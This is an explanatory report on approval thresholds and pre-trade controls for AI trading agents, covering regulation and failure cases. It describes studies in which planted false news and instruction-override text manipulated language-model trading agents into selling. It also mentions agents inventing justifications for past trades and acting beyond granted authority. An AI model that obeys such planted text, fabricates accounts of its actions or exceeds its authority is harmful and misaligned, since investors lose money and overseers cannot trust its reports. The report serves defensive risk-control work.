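# Human Approval Thresholds for AI-Driven Trading

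## How an AI agent's order reaches the market, and where a person can stop it

A review threshold is the size or risk level above which an automated trading system holds an order until a person approves it. Investment firms have used software to carry out trades for decades, and many let it choose the trades too. Thresholds matter more now because of trading agents, which are AI systems, often built on language models, that read news and market data, decide on trades and can place the orders themselves. A firm might let its agent trade up to $5 million of a stock without approval and require the fund's portfolio manager, who is responsible for what the fund holds, to approve anything larger.

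AI trading agents are still at an early stage. Ruppert's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* reports what member firms told staff at FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers. It lists "trade execution agents" among six types of agent that the industry is beginning to explore. The risks it names include agents acting without human approval or beyond the authority their user meant to give. Hua, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Quantitative Trading* that most systems concentrate on discovering signals, and that few connect those signals to portfolio construction, execution and risk control. Most of the evidence on execution comes from backtests, replays of old data or dry runs.

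### Three kinds of system

The simplest system follows a fixed rule, such as "If a company reports earnings at least 10% above the average forecast, buy $1 million of its stock." The person who approves this algorithm can read all of it and knows in advance every kind of order it can produce.

A statistical sentiment model adds a step by scoring each new headline, say from −1 for very bad news to +1 for very good. Its developers train it on past headlines and the price moves that followed. A fixed rule then acts on the score, for instance by buying $1 million of the stock when it passes 0.8. People can't read the model as they can the rule, but they can run it on ten thousand old headlines and count the mistakes, and the rule still limits the orders. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) from ESMA, the EU's markets supervisor, describes this arrangement at some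 firms, where advanced AI generates signals and traditional algorithms turn them into orders, often with no person in between.

A language-model agent chooses its own steps. Given the same headline, it may open the company's latest filing, look up a competitor, decide the competitor is the better trade and pick a size that no rule prescribed. Someone who approves the agent in advance therefore knows much less about any particular order, which is a large part of the case for having a person review each one.

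Real systems mix these kinds. *Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language-model analysts report on company news and the economy to a coordinator. The coordinator sets the weight of each stock and the cash reserve, and fixed rules handle execution. The system's simulated account (real prices, no real money) returned 34.5% between March 11 and August 28, 2026, against 14.4% for a fund tracking the S&P 500, though the account had a larger maximum drawdown. But the account ran on rule-based fallbacks, and the researchers tested the language-model versions only by replaying the period afterwards. The return is therefore evidence about the portfolio engine, but provides little evidence about the agents. Anyone setting an approval threshold for such a system has to know which component chose the security, the direction and the size.

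### From headline to execution

Suppose a $500 million fund runs a language-model agent, and at 10:02 a headline reports a large government contract for an engineering company. (The fund, the company and their figures are invented.) The agent scores the headline and expects the stock to rise by 1%. Other traders read the same news, so the expected profit shrinks with each minute of delay. The signal half-life is the time it takes for half of that profit to disappear. If the decay is steady, an expected gain E with a half-life h falls to E × 2^(−t/h) after a delay t. With a half-life of 30 minutes, the expected gain is 0.5% at 10:32 and 0.25% at 11:02.

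Next the agent names a security, a direction and a size. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026), a benchmark run on historical data, prints its models' instructions, which call for only a symbol, an action (buy, sell or target), a weight between 0 and 1, a fraction for sales and a short reason. Here the agent returns "buy" and a weight of 0.02. Ordinary software then converts the weight into an order for 200,000 shares, since 2% of $500 million is $10 million and each share costs $50. The $10 million is the order's notional value, the quantity multiplied by the price.

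A misplaced decimal point in the weight would turn the order into one for $100 million, and the reason attached would be just as persuasive. Zhang (2026), in *AllPath*, describes a units error in a personal trading agent that has run on a paper account since August 2026. The agent's rules for adding to a position in Nvidia capped the position's weight at "less than 12", meaning percent, but the target weight was written as a decimal, 0.2, so the cap could never take effect. The agent's nightly review found the mistake, and the operator approved the correction.

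Software then compares the order with the fund's portfolio limits. It checks whether the fund has enough cash, whether the fund may hold the stock, and whether the new position would exceed, say, 5% of the fund. An order that fails goes no further, and there is little reason to ask a person about it. If the order passes, the system compares its value with the fund's review threshold. This order reaches the fund's $5 million threshold, so the system holds it and notifies the portfolio manager.

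Once she approves, an execution algorithm splits the parent order, the whole intended trade of 200,000 shares, into perhaps 400 child orders of 500 shares each. It does this to limit market impact, the price movement that an order causes at the expense of whoever placed it. If the fund's own buying raises its average price from $50.00 to $50.20, the impact costs $40,000 out of an expected profit of $100,000. The $5 million threshold has to apply to the parent order, because each child order is worth only $25,000 and would never be held.

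Each child order passes through pre-trade controls, which are automatic checks made before the order reaches the trading venue. The FIX messaging standard, a common language for electronic orders, has separate codes for checks on price, notional value and quantity in the FIX Trading Community's *ValueCheckTypeCodeSet*. Separate checks are useful because a modest number of shares at a mistyped price can pass a quantity check. Controls also differ in who can release the order. A hard block stops an order and the trader cannot override it, so a firm with a $25 million maximum rejects the mistaken $100 million order outright. A soft block pauses the order with a warning. At $8 million, the trader sees an alert and must, for example, retype the quantity to continue. A review threshold is not a hard block, because one person's approval releases the order, so a firm that has a threshold still needs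 hard blocks behind it.

The broker also runs its own checks on orders. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), written by staff of the US securities regulator, explains that brokers with access to a market must block orders that exceed a customer's credit threshold, breach price or size limits, or appear to be duplicates. The checks apply whether a trader typed the order or a computer generated it, and a portfolio manager's approval does not exempt an order from them. The rule itself, published in the Federal Register as *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), requires the checks to stay under the broker's "direct and exclusive control".

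Finally, the venue matches the child orders with sellers. The fund then owns the shares and can undo the trade only by selling them at whatever price the market offers.

### When $10 million is a large order

Traders judge an order's size against average daily volume (ADV), the amount of a security that changes hands on a typical day. Suppose two stocks both cost $50. In the first, 40 million shares trade a day, worth $2 billion, so a fund's $10 million order is 0.5% of ADV. In the second, 400,000 shares trade a day, worth $20 million, so the same order is 50% of ADV. If the execution algorithm limits itself to 10% of the volume, it takes about 20 minutes to fill the order in the first stock and five days in the second. Only the second order is a block trade in the working sense, meaning it is large enough relative to normal trading to need special handling.

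US rules define "block size" as at least 10,000 shares or stock with a market value of at least $200,000, according to the eCFR's *NMS security designation and definitions*. The same rules exclude stock orders of $200,000 or more, and options orders of $50,000 or more, from the definition of a "customer order". None of these figures depends on how much the security trades. The $10 million order is fifty times the $200,000 minimum in both stocks, but a $250,000 order in the busier one would also qualify as a block, at about one eight-thousandth of a day's volume. A firm that used the legal definition as its review threshold would send its portfolio manager many routine orders.

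### Who sees the order

Four parties handle the order, and each sees a different part of it.

| Role | What they see | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Portfolio manager | The fund's holdings, the reason for the trade, its full intended size | The whole trade before release; afterwards, whatever remains of it |
| Trader | Child orders, live prices and volume, progress so far | The execution algorithm; any order paused by a soft block |
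| Risk manager | Exposure across funds and desks, limits, alerts | Requests to exceed a limit; an algorithm or a whole desk |
| Broker | Orders as they arrive, the customer's use of credit | Any order outside the broker's limits; all of the customer's orders |

The broker can catch a $100 million order from a customer whose limit is $50 million, but not a $10 million order in the wrong company, because it doesn't see the headline or the reason behind the order. The portfolio manager has to catch that error. The risk manager is useful only if independent of the trader. According to ESMA, the head of a trading desk does not count as independent of the desk's traders, and an IT department lacks the authority to challenge them.

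An agent changes the portfolio manager's job in particular. Traditionally, portfolio managers propose trades, risk teams challenge them, investment committees approve allocations and compliance staff review the activity afterwards, according to the CFA Institute blog post *When AI Trades, Who Is Responsible?* (2026). The post argues that when software proposes the trades, the decision that matters becomes the design of the system and its limits. This slightly overstates the change for a fund with a review threshold, where the portfolio manager still decides on individual trades that the agent proposes.

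### Approving, watching and reviewing

A person can act at five points: when the firm approves the strategy, when it sets the limits, when a single order waits for approval, while orders are executing, and after they have executed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes approval checkpoints "in the loop" from monitoring "on the loop" and from batch review, and acknowledges that people cannot approve every action as agents carry out longer chains of them. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) notes that monitoring scales better because people step in only when needed.

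If the person does nothing, an order that requires approval is held, while one that is only monitored goes to market. A system that sends the order unless the portfolio manager objects within 60 seconds is monitoring with a short delay, even though it may look like approval on her screen. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that if an agent takes an irreversible step before it asks, the exchange only notifies the person and gives them no control.

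Approval of the strategy comes earliest and covers the most. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known in the industry as RTS 6, sets organisational rules for algorithmic trading. It requires a person designated by senior management to authorise each deployment or substantial update. It also requires firms to set limits before deployment on the number of instruments, the price, value and number of orders, the positions and the number of venues. A daily limit of $50 million, for example, is set once and applies to every order that follows. It can also catch what approval of single orders misses, such as a position that grows risky through many individually unremarkable trades. Limits work only if the agent cannot change them. Zhang let the agent revise its trading rules but froze the field that determines whether it may trade without approval.

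That field has four settings. "Notify" tells the operator that a rule has fired, "confirm" puts the order in a queue for approval, "auto" executes it within risk caps, and "hard" marks a rule that leaves the agent no discretion. Twelve stock orders went through the queue, and the operator, who also co-wrote the paper, approved eleven. That sample is far too small to measure how good the approvals were. In Europe, ESMA counts an order as algorithmic trading if a computer determined its price, quantity or timing, even if a trader then authorised it.

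While the order is executing, the trader and the risk manager watch for trouble. RTS 6 requires alerts within five seconds of the event, but software can send many orders in that time. Their strongest tool is the kill function, which cancels all of a system's open orders at once. The firm must be able to cancel any or all outstanding orders at any or all venues, according to ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017). If the fund has bought 60,000 of its 200,000 shares when someone uses the kill function, the open child orders are cancelled but the fund still holds the 60,000 shares.

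Reviewing an order after it has gone out can only stop later orders. Once Zhang's system began applying the agent's rule changes without approval, the operator removed 11 of the 19 rules the agent had added, after a median of eight days. It is uncertain whether those rules were wrong, since the operator may have had other reasons to restructure a strategy, but any orders they triggered before then had already gone out. Reviewers also need records that nobody can alter. *Agentic Trading* (2026) warns that a language model asked to explain a past trade may invent a strategic reason for a random failure, and recommends checking its explanation against fixed logs.

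A firm can test its reviewers as well as its software. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends measuring what people detect, how well they intervene and how long they take. One way to measure detection is to give reviewers deliberately faulty test orders, known as seeded errors. The risk manager might add 20 of them to the queue over three months, including one with an extra zero in the quantity and another for a company with a similar name, and make sure that none can reach the broker. If the portfolio manager approves six, she has caught the other 14, or 70%.

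## How trading on news goes wrong

The $10 million order for the engineering company's shares makes sense only if the contract is real, the news is new, the agent has understood it and picked the right company, and the software has sized the position correctly. When one of these conditions fails, the order often looks no different. Even a sound order can lose money if thousands of other agents place the same trade in the same minute.

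### False news

On April 23, 2013, hackers from the Syrian Electronic Army took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The S&P 500 lost an estimated $136 billion within three minutes, according to Wang and Saxena's *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026). In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), they blame automated systems that acted on one unverified headline. That is plausible, but the fall doesn't show how much of the selling was automated, and people could also have read the tweet and sold within three minutes.

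The false report of a tariff pause in April 2025 began with a Fox News interview. Asked whether the president would consider a 90-day pause, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the president would decide. The first post on X claiming a pause was coming appeared at 10:11 a.m., according to a CNN analysis relayed in Market Realist's *Turns out, an AI-generated fake news has the power to trigger* (2026). CNBC put the claim in a banner, and Reuters repeated it, citing CNBC. The S&P 500 rose about 6% in ten minutes, adding some $2.4 trillion in value, and lost most of the gain after the White House denied the report at 10:40. Those figures come from the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *لغز 15 دقيقة.. تريليونات تتأرجح في وول ستريت*.

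Both accounts are second-hand, and Al Bayan puts the episode in the wrong year, so its figures are best treated as approximate. Al Bayan also reports that stocks rose sharply from about 10:08, three minutes before the post that CNN identified. Some traders may have been reacting to the interview, or one of the times may be wrong. It is also not known who bought. Market Realist points to small investors who follow social media and Al Bayan mentions algorithms, but neither has data on the buyers.

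The software in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* marks a story as confirmed if a regulatory filing, the company's own release or two independent outlets carry it. The rule is sensible, but a program that applied it by only counting outlets would have confirmed the false report, because CNBC and Reuters both carried it, even though Reuters was quoting CNBC.

Language-model agents are easy to fool in tests. For *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena built a simple trading agent on GPT-4o-mini, an older, cheap model, and fed it invented news about 15 US stocks. The false news changed the agent's decision in 62% of 3,750 runs. Text that tried to override its instructions succeeded only 14% of the time, and the decision never changed in 150 repeat runs with nothing added. Because the agent's instructions are to act on news, it can follow them and still make the trade the attacker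 wants. Larger models gave only partial protection.

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* covers newer models. Each held 300 shares of a company and saw an unsourced report that it was under investigation for accounting irregularities. GPT-5.6 Luna sold in 77% of cases, and DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold in all of them. Nearly every sale covered the whole position. The researchers then replayed four hoaxes that had moved real markets, including the fake press release that cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion of market value in 16 minutes in 2000. The table gives the share of decisions in which each model sold.

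| Hoax | GPT-5.6 Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulex press release, 2000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Associated Press tweet, 2013 | Almost never | 99% | 96% |
| Eli Lilly tweet, 2022 | 0% | 25% | 97% |
| Pentagon explosion report, 2023 | Almost never | 99% | 90% |

Luna usually replied that the Associated Press and Pentagon reports needed confirmation, as a careful analyst would, but it sold every time on the press release. Gemini's result depended on a change the researchers had made to the tweet, replacing "Barack Obama" with "the President". When they put the name back, Gemini sold in only 28% of cases, and most of its other replies named the 2013 hack or called the report a hoax. A firm that tests its agent on famous hoaxes may therefore learn only that the model can recognize them.

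Steady returns don't prove that an agent resists false news, either. *TradeTrap* (2025) compares an agent that adapts its plan with one that follows fixed steps. Coordinated false news pulled the adaptive agent's results back toward the benchmark. The fixed agent's returns held up better, but it still based its decisions on the false stories.

### Old news

News sites republish and update stories for days. If an agent treats the third article about a contract as news of a new contract, it expects a price rise that has already happened. *Buy the Rumor, Sell the News* (Kargarzadeh, Khaledian and colleagues, 2026) sorted 4.57 million articles on about 3,000 US stocks into stories and found that 55% followed up on an earlier story.

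They also measured when prices moved. From five days before publication to the close of publication day, the average stock moved 0.58% in the direction of the news, after adjusting for the overall market. Twenty days later, the move had shrunk to 0.20%. Some articles describe price moves that have already happened, which makes the early move look larger than it was. When the researchers counted only first reports, the move up to and including the day of earnings news fell from 1.41% to 1.02%, but their conclusions about what followed publication still held. Compared with similar stocks in the news, stocks with earnings, dividend or analyst news kept drifting in the direction of the news for weeks, while those with news about product launches or leadership changes tended to reverse.

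Other measurements find that news loses most of its trading value quickly. *The Information Content of News Embeddings* (2026) forecast returns from headlines and tested how long the forecasts stayed useful. Using the Llama-2 model, the part of the forecast that reflected the type of event had a covariance with returns of 0.77 at first and 0.01 after the first trading day. Most of what remained by the fifth day reflected which company was in the news, which a trader could have known beforehand. The evidence over shorter periods is thinner, but among the 56 large US stocks in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, what was left of a headline's price move after an hour was not measurably above zero. The 30-minute half-life in the earlier example may therefore be too long for a large stock, in which case waiting for approval would lose more of the trade's value than the example suggests.

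The advantage has probably shrunk as more traders use the same tools. In 2023, Alejandro Lopez-Lira and Yuehua Tang reported that ChatGPT's scores of headlines predicted the next day's returns. *Track or Follow?* (2026) reports that by early 2024, trading on the next-day drift after such scores had a Sharpe ratio (return relative to its variability) of only 1.22. It also tests a system that trades on web news. For 81% of the news items, the two-day window for measuring the price reaction had closed before the system could trade at the next opening.

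An agent can mistake old news for new because a document, such as a company report, may reach it weeks after publication. *When News Gets Old* (2026) separates the publication date from the arrival date and describes a filter that sets a report's signal to zero once the report is more than eight weeks old. Without the filter, the signal stays active until the company's next report.

Mixed-up times can also lead a firm to approve a bad strategy. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* tested a rule that buys a stock after good earnings headlines and bets against it after bad ones. The rule earned 0.32% per trade when headlines were matched to prices by date. It lost 0.07% per trade when each headline was shown only after its publication minute and the trade was made at the next market opening. The difference came from 178 headlines published after the market had closed, which the first version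 had traded on before they came out.

### Misread stories and wrong companies

Suppose a court blocks the purchase of a small drug maker. The news is bad for the drug maker's shareholders, who won't get the price the buyer offered, but may be good for a rival bidder. An agent that matches the story to the wrong company trades the wrong stock, and the reason it gives for the trade still cites a real article.

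Even sorting articles by subject produces many errors at this scale. Kargarzadeh and colleagues had a language model label a sample of their articles, then trained a much smaller model to copy its labels. Their labels for the main subject matched on 87.5% of 10,000 test articles. Sending doubtful cases back to the language model raised the estimated agreement to 95% across the whole collection. That still leaves more than 200,000 articles with a label the language model would not have given, and the language model itself makes mistakes.

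Adding more agents doesn't reliably catch a misreading. CFA Institute's *The Self-Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes how agents further down a chain treat an early mistake as fact, and how reviewing agents tend to endorse what they review, particularly when they share an underlying model. The tests in *Fake News, Real Crashes* partly support this. When several agents debated the false news as equals, it still changed the decision in 74% of cases. When one agent gathered the others' views and made the decision, that fell to 9%. A portfolio manager who reads that "three analyst agents agree" still can't rule out that all three may have repeated the same misreading.

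A firm can't count on detecting the problem from its returns either. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, two models traded three past periods with the correct headlines, with no headlines, and with other companies' headlines. The agents did use the news, giving it as the reason for 29% of their decisions when the headlines were correct. Compared with those runs, returns averaged 0.3 percentage points lower without headlines and 2.2 points lower with other companies' headlines. Each comparison used 18 pairs of runs, and both differences could be due to chance.

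One explanation is that the agents had little skill to lose. The full study covers 91 runs of six models, and no run earned a significant return beyond what its exposure to the market and to common investment styles explains. The stocks the agents picked did no better than random stocks from the same sector. The models were small and mid-sized, and stronger ones may do better.

Live tests, which no model can have memorised, are not encouraging either. *AI-Trader* (2025) ran agents in real time on US stocks, Chinese stocks and cryptocurrencies, and most had poor returns and weak risk management. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) found that a model's scores on general tests were a poor guide to how well it traded. *When Agents Trade* (2025) compared four agent designs in live markets and found that the design affected the results more than the model did. *StockBench* (2025) instead replays months that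 came after the models' training, so they can't remember the prices. All of these tests are short, so luck has a large effect on the results, and a good quarter is weak evidence that an agent's next order is sound. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, two runs of the same model that differed only in random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average.

### The right trade at the wrong size

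An agent can understand a request and still send the wrong amount. In February 2026 Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave an agent called Lobstar Wilde an X account and a cryptocurrency wallet holding $50,000. Strangers created a token in the agent's name and gave it 5% of the supply. The agent began buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token at a time and sending it to people who asked for money. On February 22 a man asked for 4 solana, about $320, saying his uncle had tetanus. The agent bought about $300 worth of the token, then sent him all 52 million tokens in its wallet.

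Pash, writing as pashpashpash, explains the error in his own account, *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. A tool name longer than 200 characters had crashed the agent's previous session, so he started a new one and told the agent to read its old conversations. From these it picked up its habit of giving tokens away, but not the fact that it already owned 52 million. It checked its balance only after buying more, and mistook the total for the amount it had just bought.

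The size of the loss depends on how one counts. Pash puts it at roughly $450,000, while the agent's post, quoted by ForkLog, puts it at $250,000. According to SolanaFloor, the recipient sold the tokens for only about $40,000, probably because there were too few buyers for so many at once. The explanation rests on Pash's word, and MEXC's *5 Things We Know About the AI Bot* (2026) notes that some users suspected a publicity stunt.

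The summary in OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) attributes the transfer to the agent misinterpreting the request, but according to Pash, the agent understood the request and misread its own wallet. If Pash is right, a reviewer who checked only the reason for the transfer would have found nothing wrong with it. Comparing the 52 million tokens with the $300 purchase would have exposed the mistake at once.

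A review threshold catches this kind of error well. A $1,000 threshold would have held the transfer, provided that software calculated the value from the tokens about to leave the wallet. If the software had relied on the agent's own description of a $300 gift, the transfer would have gone through. An article by the comparison site Finder, carried by Boston 25 News, recommends spending limits and manual approval but says that none of its advice would have stopped Lobstar Wilde, partly because the mistake happened in seconds. But the agent's speed would not have mattered if the transfer had to wait for a person's approval.

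### Many agents, one headline

Agents that share a model and a news feed can make the same mistake at the same time. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* simulated one hour of trading in a single $100 stock. Each agent held 300 shares, made a trading decision every four minutes, and sold as often as the real models had in the earlier tests. A false headline alone lowered the price by 0.1%. With agents that behaved like DeepSeek's model, the price fell by at least 5% in 2% of runs with 100 agents, 92% of runs with 200, and every run with 300 or more.

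Each agent's sale was worth about $30,000, too little for most firms to review. Together, 400 agents held $12 million of stock and pushed the price down by almost 10%. Selling the same amount gradually over ten minutes, with no agents in the market, lowered it by only 2.6%. US exchanges pause trading when a large stock moves too far too fast, but this pause did not start in any of 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents. The orders arrived over four minutes, so the average price used to set the limit fell along with the market.

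The simulated market was thin, and its agents were unusually well synchronised. When each agent traded on its own cycle of between one and ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of runs, but 600 still crashed it in 97%. Requiring hundreds of owners to approve their agents' orders would probably also spread out the selling, but the simulation did not test this.

The US chief executive of the trading platform Moomoo estimates that AI agents could account for 20% of its volume by the end of 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. In the same report, the former quantitative trader Irene Aldridge warns that agents reading the same public data may crowd into similar positions. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* provides some evidence for this, as all five models that traded regularly were more likely to buy the stocks with the most positive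 news. Crowding can also happen without language models. In 2007, a number of quantitative funds rushed to sell at once and suffered deep losses.

### What order size leaves out

The size of an order helps in estimating how much a mistake would cost, but not much in estimating how likely the mistake is. Suppose an order is worth N, has a probability p of being based on an error, and would lose a fraction m of its value in that case. The expected loss is p × N × m, but a size threshold takes only N into account.

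In an example with invented probabilities, the $500 million fund's $5 million threshold holds a routine $8 million purchase of an index fund. That order has a 0.1% chance of error and would lose 2% if wrong, so its expected loss is $160. The same threshold releases a $2 million purchase based on a single social-media post. That order has a 20% chance of error and would lose 5% if wrong, so its expected loss is $20,000.

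False news need not produce large orders. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, 95.1% of successful attacks changed the agent's action, for instance from holding to selling, and the other 4.9% changed only the quantity. The agent typically committed about $16,000 of its available $20,000, which is most of a small account but far below any dollar threshold a fund would set.

One cause can also produce many small errors. Suppose the fund's agent believes a false report that the government has cancelled a defence programme, and sells $3 million of stock in each of 12 suppliers. The fund has sold $36 million, but no order reached the threshold. The 12 sales share the same risk because they all depend on one report. A limit on the combined value of related orders would catch them. Lowering the threshold to $2 million would too, but the portfolio manager would then have many more routine orders to review,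 and the agent could still sell the same $36 million in 40 orders of $900,000 that she would never see.

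## What regulators require before an automated order is sent

EU, US and UK rules on automated orders require limits that software enforces and named people who answer for the systems. None of them sets a size above which a portfolio manager must approve a trade, so the $500 million fund chose its $5 million threshold itself and could have chosen $50 million or no threshold. In a few situations, a person must also act before trading can continue, and a firm could easily confuse these with its own review threshold.

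### Who and what the EU rules cover

RTS 6, the EU standard on algorithmic trading, applies to investment firms, a legal category that often excludes fund managers. MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, exempts many fund managers unless they are members or participants of a trading venue. A fund that trades only through a broker may have no duties under RTS 6, but its broker does. When one firm's algorithm starts an order and another firm executes it, ESMA treats the executing firm as engaged in algorithmic trading. A firm that buys its agent from a vendor remains fully responsible for it and should be able to suspend it without the vendor's consent.

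ESMA looks at whether a computer set any part of the order, so a person's approval doesn't take the order outside these rules. Suppose the agent only tells the portfolio manager that the engineering company has won a contract. If she decides to buy 200,000 shares and a trader enters the order by hand, this isn't algorithmic trading. It would be if the agent proposed the 200,000 shares, however carefully she read the proposal, or if she picked the number herself but software split the order into smaller ones.

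Human involvement does matter for one narrow exemption. The European Commission excludes an algorithm from the testing requirements if it only makes investment decisions and people execute its orders by non-automated means. The example fund would not qualify, because an algorithm executes its orders after the portfolio manager approves them.

### The limits a firm must set

Articles 15 and 16 of the standard set out the controls. The wording here comes from the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/* (2016), the adopted text before it was numbered. Article 15 requires five automatic controls. The settings in this table are invented.

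| Control | What it limits | Example setting | What it would stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price collar | The price of an order, singly and over a period | Within 5% of the last price | A bid of $500 for a $50 share |
| Maximum order value | Notional value | $25 million | The mistaken $100 million order |
| Maximum order volume | Number of shares | 500,000 | An order for 2 million shares at $1 each |
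| Message limit | Orders sent, changed or cancelled | 100 a second | Software that keeps sending and cancelling one order |
| Execution throttle | How often a strategy has run | 20 times | An agent that buys again each time a site republishes a story |

The value and volume limits must stop "uncommonly large" orders, but the regulation does not define that phrase with a number. ESMA confirms that firms set the figures at their own discretion, taking into account factors such as their risk tolerance, the instruments they trade and how liquid those instruments are.

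Article 15 also requires limits on market and credit risk. A firm must base them on factors that include its capital, its strategy, how long it has traded by algorithm and how far it relies on outside vendors. A firm in its first year with an agent built on another company's model therefore has a legal as well as a practical reason to start with tight limits.

Where appropriate, controls must cover exposure to a single client, instrument, trader or desk, or that of the whole firm. These limits are the most likely to restrict the agent's 12 sales of defence stocks at $3 million each. A $20 million limit on the hourly change in the desk's exposure would stop the seventh sale, which would bring the total to $21 million.

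### When a person has to act

Two parts of Article 15 require a decision from a named member of staff. One is the execution throttle, under which the system must switch off after a strategy has run a set number of times, "until re-enabled by a designated staff member". That person restarts the strategy but doesn't approve individual trades. The firm has to decide what the staff member should check before restarting it. For an agent that trades on news, the obvious check is whether the repeated trades all came from one story.

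Article 15(6) covers orders that a firm's own controls have blocked but that the firm still wants to send. Sending such an order is "subject to verification by the risk management function and authorisation by a designated individual". The firm may use this procedure only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances.

Suppose an investment firm runs the agent with a hard block at $25 million, and the agent proposes a $30 million order. The order exceeds the $5 million review threshold, so the portfolio manager reviews and approves it. Because it also exceeds the hard block, risk staff must then verify it, perhaps by confirming that the size is intended and that the firm can bear the position, and the designated individual must authorise it. The portfolio manager's approval doesn't replace the risk check, and it counts as the authorisation only if the firm has designated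 her to give it.

This procedure is the closest the EU rules come to requiring human approval of a trade because of its size. But the firm picks the size, and the regulation doesn't require a portfolio manager to make the decision. The procedure is also limited to exceptional circumstances, so a firm would have trouble justifying its use for every order above $5 million.

ESMA does not want traders to override a hard block, even with someone else's consent, unless the firm has first thoroughly reviewed the limit behind it. Risk and compliance staff should take part in any change to that limit. This is slightly at odds with Article 15(6), which provides for letting a single trade through. A cautious firm can satisfy both by having its risk staff review the limit before anyone authorises the trade.

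Article 16 requires firms to monitor their trading while they are sending orders. ESMA reads it as requiring both the trader in charge of the algorithm and someone independent to do the monitoring. The article lists the trader, the risk management function "or" an independent risk control function, which read literally would let the trader monitor alone, but a firm that relied on that reading would probably have to defend it to its supervisor. The people who monitor must watch for disorderly trading across all the markets and products the firm trades, and must be able to act on it, if necessary by withdrawing from the market in an orderly way. Regulators and trading venues must be able to reach them at all times. These duties continue after the portfolio manager approves an order, so a firm can't substitute her approval for monitoring the execution.

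### ESMA's 2026 briefing

ESMA's February 2026 briefing is non-binding, but ESMA encourages national supervisors to use it in authorisations and inspections. The briefing grew out of a 2024 check of firms' pre-trade controls, which followed the 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets. That crash later contributed to penalties for Citigroup. Most firms had such controls, but ESMA found that their practices often diverged and were "not always robust".

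According to the briefing, hard blocks are mandatory for firms under RTS 6 and soft blocks are strongly recommended. A block that the trader or the trading desk can override is not a hard block, whatever the firm calls it. Traders must also be unable to get round a hard block by slicing the order. A firm whose only check on size is an approval screen that the desk controls therefore has no hard block and does not comply.

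Soft blocks should have lower limits than hard blocks and alert both the trader and the staff who monitor trading. ESMA recommends requiring the trader to take an active step to continue. Retyping "2,000,000" gives a person a second chance to notice an extra zero, but an agent can resubmit the same number in a fraction of a second, in which case the warning achieves nothing. The briefing doesn't cover this case. A firm using an agent would need to send the warning to a person or treat the soft limit as a hard one for the agent.

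ESMA also expects limits on value and volume to apply to the parent order, to each child order and to the running total. The limit on the running total catches errors that the other two miss. The $10 million parent order is within the $25 million limit, and so is each of its 400 child orders of $25,000. If a fault makes the software send the whole batch again, every child order passes and the fund buys $20 million of stock, unless a check on the running total stops the 401st order.

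The briefing comes closest to addressing trading agents in its guidance on calibration. When firms set their limits, ESMA expects them to consider the "full range" of their trading signals, including those from generative AI and other non-deterministic technology. The example agent usually returns a weight of about 0.02, which means an order of $10 million. But the format allows weights up to 1, and a weight of 1 would put the entire $500 million fund into one stock. The firm has to know how its controls would handle a weight of 1, even if the agent has never returned one.

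A firm must also timestamp, approve and record material changes to its algorithms. ESMA lists retraining a model, replacing a data feed or an outside provider, and altering thresholds among the changes that may call for new tests. It warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Changes are harder to manage with language models than with older software, because a vendor may update the model behind the agent and some agents, like Zhang's, edit their own rules. A firm whose agent edits its own rules has to decide which changes the agent may make overnight and which are substantial updates that must wait for the designated person.

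Under the briefing, firms should also be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. Fixed logs are better evidence for this than the agent's own account of its reasons.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act separately requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can monitor them, override their output and stop them. ESMA states that AI-based algorithmic trading is not currently a high-risk use under the Act. A trading agent therefore doesn't fall under Article 14 merely because it trades.

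The list of high-risk uses is open to review every year, so trading could be added. Even then, Article 14 requires that people be able to intervene but sets no order size above which they must. A firm should also check what else its agent does, because another use, such as assessing individuals' creditworthiness, may be high-risk by itself.

Transparency duties can already apply. If a broker's AI agent takes instructions directly from customers, the Act may require the broker to tell customers that they are dealing with AI. This disclosure doesn't give anyone a chance to stop an order.

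### Brokers in the United States

The main US rule on pre-trade controls is the SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5. It applies to brokers and dealers that trade directly on an exchange or an alternative trading system (a venue that matches orders without being an exchange), or that let customers trade there through them. It doesn't apply to a fund that is only a customer.

The broker must set its credit thresholds and its price and size limits in advance. The rule requires them to be "appropriate" but gives no dollar figures. Suppose the broker allows the fund $50 million of orders a day, and the fund has already placed $45 million. The broker's system must reject the engineering order because it would take the total to $55 million, even though the order is sound and the portfolio manager has approved it.

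The broker must have exclusive control of these checks. It can use software from a vendor that is independent of its customers, but it can't let the fund decide the settings. However, a broker may assign certain regulatory checks by written contract to a customer that is itself a registered broker-dealer. Because the broker controls the checks, a trading agent that has gained access to every system at the fund still can't raise the broker's limits unless the broker's own security fails too.

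The rule also makes a senior person accountable by requiring the broker's chief executive, or an equivalent officer, to certify each year that the controls comply. The executive certifies the system as a whole and never sees the individual orders.

### Investment advisers

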